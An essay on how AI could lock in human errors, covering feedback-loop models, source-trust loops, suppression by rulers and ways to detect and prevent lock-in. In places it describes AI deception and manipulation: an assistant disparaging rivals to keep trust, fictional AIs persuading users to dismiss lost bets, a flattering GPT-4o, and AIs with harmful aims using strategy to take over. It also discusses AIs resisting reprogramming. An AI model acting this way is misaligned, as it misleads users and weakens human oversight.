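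As machines take over reasoning, early errors could become permanent in three ways. People could act on a false belief and be unable to undo the result. Poor reasoning tools could lead people to choose more poor tools. Or powerful people could block accurate machines because they dislike the answers.

### Choices made before good advice arrives

Hanson expects delusions to fade, but his essay on Overcoming Bias suggests that our descendants may remember how much once depended on "a few crucial coordination choices", such as those about nuclear weapons, bioterrorism, global warming and rampaging robots. The world is now so connected that everyone can agree on something, or blunder into it, together. Hanson thinks universal agreement and universal destruction will both be far harder once people have spread across space. The present could therefore be one of the last times when a single decision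 binds everyone.

Suppose governments permanently divided up the resources of space because they wrongly thought only large states could use them. Later generations might all know this was false and still be unable to make the owners give anything back.

Good advice could prevent such a mistake if it came in time. People often put off hard questions about advanced AI because AI may soon help to answer them. In Forethought's *Project ideas* (2024), Lukas Finnveden calls this one of the best arguments for waiting, but points out that AI may create a problem before it can analyse the problem well. If AI could design dangerous viruses in 2028 but could not give reliable advice on controlling them until 2030, governments would have to make decisions for two years without that advice. Finnveden therefore wants developers to improve AI's skill at forecasting, philosophy and spotting dishonest arguments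 faster than its other skills.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, gives this worry some support. In one test, models had to speed up a program that trains a small AI. A model from May 2025 made it about three times as fast, and one from April 2026 made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic's models still lagged well behind people at choosing which goals to pursue.

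They were improving at this too, though. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had led a project off course, and asked models what they would have done next. An AI judge that knew how each project had ended preferred the model's choice over the researcher's 51 per cent of the time for the best model of November 2025, and 64 per cent for the best model of April 2026. Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly, so this does not show that the models had better judgement in general. A mistake in a research project also shows up fairly soon, while the flaws in a treaty may take decades to appear.

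### Tools that help choose the next tools

Forethought's *The good, the bad and the ugly* (2026) argues that early differences in how well people reason could grow, because people judge new tools partly with the tools and information they already have. If an assistant has convinced its user that a good newspaper is unreliable, the user will trust a better assistant less when it quotes that newspaper. Such a mistake can also spread to other beliefs. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* explains that someone who takes an AI's word about which sources to trust may then form many other beliefs from those sources without checking them.

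Forethought gives the Scientific Revolution and the Enlightenment as examples of good reasoning that reinforced itself. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that theoretical arguments won over the first people to use scientific methods, but that the methods spread because they led to discoveries that industry could use and others could check. Forethought's example of bad reasoning that reinforces itself is cults, which often have members move in together and cut off friends and relatives who ask questions. Scientology treats psychiatrists' rejection of its claims as evidence of a conspiracy, so each new objection seems to confirm the belief.

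AI adds feedback loops that could preserve early errors. Developers train new models partly on text that older models wrote. Marchal and colleagues cite an estimate that AI wrote some or all of about 9 per cent of recent American news articles. Early AI systems also shape what users expect, and therefore what companies can sell.

Forethought accepts that such loops have tended to correct themselves. High standards of reasoning take effort to maintain, and people relax when things are going well. Spreading falsehoods takes willing helpers, and people resist more as the distortion gets worse. Deceivers become subtler when fact-checking improves, and people who have lost trust find new ways to check claims. But AI could do the work of both maintaining standards and spreading falsehoods, and it could change what people read faster than they can adapt. Forethought therefore thinks it "decently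 likely" that people will end up reasoning much better or much worse than they ever have.

There are limits to how accurate or how mistaken people's understanding can become. Some things stay unpredictable however good the tools are. Even badly misled people run into facts that contradict their beliefs or hear from people in other countries, though less often if AI filters everything they see.

### When a loop overwhelms new evidence

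The total effect of a feedback loop can level off, as it does when each round has half the effect of the one before, or it can run away. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) worked out where the boundary between these outcomes lies in a simple case.

In their model, one AI and many users try to estimate a quantity by repeatedly measuring it, with random errors. Each user reports an overall belief to the AI, which combines the reports and sends everyone the result. The users treat this result as independent evidence, although it is partly based on their own earlier reports. They become more confident, and the AI treats their greater confidence as new evidence.

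Let n be the number of users, a the weight that the AI gives to each user's stated confidence, and b the weight that each user gives to the AI's. One round trip multiplies the recycled confidence by

n × a × b

If this is 1 or less, the group eventually reaches the truth, but if it is more than 1, the group settles permanently on a wrong value. With 100 users, that happens even when both weights are only slightly above one tenth.

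If the product is 1.1, then after 50 round trips the AI has counted the first measurements about 1,280 times (1 + 1.1 + 1.1² + … + 1.1⁵⁰) and the newest ones only once. Later measurements can never catch up with the first ones. If the product is 0.9, no measurement ever counts more than ten times, so the older ones all have nearly the same weight and their errors cancel.

The wrong value may still be close to the right one, because the early errors of many independent people mostly cancel out. Lock-in would do more harm if the early opinions shared a bias that later evidence would have exposed. Qiu and colleagues also accept that AI can learn from sources other than its users, and that people check facts. They leave open how much this would counteract lock-in.

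Very accurate tools could start a different loop. People who work something out for themselves often add to shared knowledge, as when an engineer fixes a rare bug and posts the solution online. In a 2026 model by Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar, summarised by the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, an AI that gives good personal advice removes much of the reason to learn. If shared knowledge then falls below a threshold, learning becomes less worthwhile and both decline together. In this model, a moderately accurate AI can leave people better off, but a very accurate one leaves them worse off.

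The three researchers propose banning AI agents until shared knowledge recovers, then permanently capping their accuracy. Few patients would accept deliberately worse advice to protect shared knowledge. AI can also add to that knowledge, as it has in mathematics, although in the model its additions would have to be very large to stop the decline. Better ways of pooling what people learn, such as public forums and open data collections, would lower the risk and make everyone better off.

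### Groups whose AIs defend their beliefs

Loops could also run separately in different groups. *A Sketch of AI-Driven Epistemic Lock-In* (Gooen, 2025), a story labelled "speculative fiction", describes how this might happen. By 2028 the political right, left and centre each have an AI that matches their outlook. The most accurate AI is slow, expensive and unpleasant to talk to, so its users are mainly hedge funds and a few academics. A rival AI becomes good at teaching its own users to distrust the accurate one.

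When the groups let their AIs bet against one another, the accurate one wins at first. Then all the AIs agree on precise facts about the near future. The losers avoid further losses by persuading their users that the bets prove nothing, or by moving to claims that are extremely hard to test. The AIs then compete for people who have not chosen a side. In the end, most people with significant resources have committed to an AI and let it manage those resources.

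In the story, developers have broadly succeeded in making AIs do what people want, so false beliefs survive without any machine going out of control. Good forecasts might not end disputes, because people could agree on next month's unemployment figure and never agree on why it rose. Whether false beliefs last depends a lot on whether true arguments are more persuasive than false ones. In the conspiracy experiments they weren't consistently more persuasive, but many believers became less convinced when an AI argued against them. A group would therefore stay locked into a false belief mainly if its members stopped hearing arguments against it.

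Some people might choose that. Shulman points out that there is little demand for a service that openly promises to lie, and that the Soviet Communist Party called its newspaper *Pravda*, or "truth". But many people prefer news that flatters their side. He imagines people who are certain of their religion, notice that honest AIs weaken people's faith, and ask an AI to help them guard against this. Finnveden adds that communities might press their members to use such filters. AI labour would also make it cheap to produce polished defences of positions that few experts support, such as that the Earth is only a few thousand years old. Wiblin replies that most people he knows would find it creepy to close themselves off, and Shulman says he has a lot of hope for that.

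### When rulers dislike the answers

A government could decide which AIs its people may use, and Shulman worries that some would. In Iran, for example, the ruling clerics might notice that some AIs weaken their users' faith and others strengthen it, and permit only the second kind. The clerics would use the approved AIs too, so they could become steadily more extreme.

He also imagines a ruling party that scores people for loyalty and uses an AI to raise the scores by making people more loyal. Mikhail Gorbachev rose to the top of the Soviet system while thinking much of it was terrible. In a party whose AI had made every official sincerely loyal, there would be nobody like him who could see what was wrong.

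Suppression can be less obvious in a democracy. Finnveden observes that nobody yet knows which side AI will take in many controversies, so opponents might still agree in advance to give weight to a method that does well in tests. Once people know its answers, those who dislike them will have a reason to deny that the method is reliable.

A false belief could also survive in the rules that machines follow. Shulman expects AI to do much of the work of armies and police eventually, and says these AIs must refuse to take part in a coup. They must also resist illegal reprogramming, or their refusal would be worthless. The same resistance would protect any mistake in their rules. Suppose the rules are based on the belief that no digital mind can suffer, and changing the rules takes a two-thirds majority. If 60 per cent of voters later reject that belief, the machines would still enforce the rules.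 Shulman wants such rules to need broad support so that no faction can seize power, but a higher threshold also makes old mistakes harder to remove.

### Why errors may still wear out

Competition limits some false beliefs. A government with false beliefs about its army or harvest may lose to one with accurate beliefs. Shulman's best guess is that AI will greatly improve people's understanding, and that they will largely agree on factual questions. However, handing decisions to AI could weaken the effect of competition. Finnveden notes that people have needed fairly accurate beliefs to gain and keep influence, and would need them less if AI made all their decisions. An investor whose AI manages money expertly could believe almost anything about the economy and stay rich. Those beliefs would still matter when the investor told the AI what to use the money for.

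Developers can also retrain AI models faster than one generation of professors replaces another. OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o soon after users complained. But retraining removes an error only if somebody notices it and wants to remove it, and training on users' current opinions could put the same error back.

Records also survive. A researcher who doubts an accepted figure can look up the original measurements or take new ones. Marchal and colleagues expect that AI agents may come to organise these archives, which would influence what people can still find and understand. Keeping copies at several independent institutions, each in control of its own, would reduce that danger.

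These checks work best on factual questions that someone can retest. They are less effective against mistakes about values, and they cannot undo an irreversible choice.

### Getting good judgement early

AIs might warn people before they make such a choice. In *Increasing AI strategic competence as a safety approach* (2026), Wei Dai proposes making AIs better at high-level strategy. Sufficiently competent AIs might realise that letting AI build ever more capable successors is too dangerous while nobody knows how to make them safe, and could then help people agree on a worldwide pause. Dai had previously hoped to improve AI's philosophical reasoning, but thinks this may be too hard. Strategy also offers little feedback, but its aims are clearer, and developers can build on simpler strategic skills that are easier to train.

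Dai warns that the plan could backfire if the AIs had harmful aims, because better strategy would help them take over. A reader replied that plenty of people already understand the danger but lack the power to coordinate the world, so AIs would add influence rather than understanding.

In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Goldhaber explains how AI advice could help with coordination. If everyone had a trustworthy adviser whose reasoning others could check, people would reach similar conclusions and know that others had too. Governments that each feared pausing alone could then pause together. The advisers must be free to conclude that no pause is needed, because nobody would have reason to trust an answer that the builders had written in advance. Goldhaber also doubts whether developers can build wise advisers as quickly as clever ones, and expects many groups to claim falsely that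 their AI is truthful.

It may therefore be harder to identify truthful AIs than to build them. In *AI for AI for Epistemics*, Forethought expects trust to become the main difficulty once AI can do most of the development work. An early, mediocre assistant could win people's trust and keep it by recommending itself and disparaging its rivals. Forethought wants systems that outsiders can inspect, and suggests that organisations too small to build the best tools could test and compare them. It also wants careful builders to release useful tools early, since some tool will win the first users anyway.

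Finnveden suggests a non-partisan government agency for AI advice, modelled on the Congressional Budget Office, which reduced the US Congress's reliance on the president's budget staff. It would be easiest to create before anyone knows which party its advice would favour.

### Signs that a loop has started

Qiu and colleagues looked for an early sign of this in about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with ChatGPT over a year. They measured how varied the ideas in users' messages were, especially about morality, politics and religion. The trend in variety turned downwards at each of the three version changes with available data. Among the heaviest users, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, although only two results were statistically significant. Over the whole year, variety fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5.

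Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and do not know why the drops happened. Variety also falls when people give up a false belief, so a drop is not always bad. A company could test whether the new version caused the drops by leaving some randomly chosen users on the old one and comparing what the two groups wrote.

Slow corrections would be a more telling sign. When researchers overturn a well-known finding, one can measure how long the main AI systems and their users take to drop it. If that delay grew from one generation of models to the next, while the models became more capable, something would be keeping old errors in place. Another sign would be growing confidence about a question on which nobody had gathered new evidence. If few people switched assistants after independent tests found a better one, that would suggest trust no longer depended on accuracy.

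Suppression might be easier to recognise. If a government banned an AI for an unwelcome answer without showing any mistake in it, that would be the clearest sign, provided people learned of the ban.
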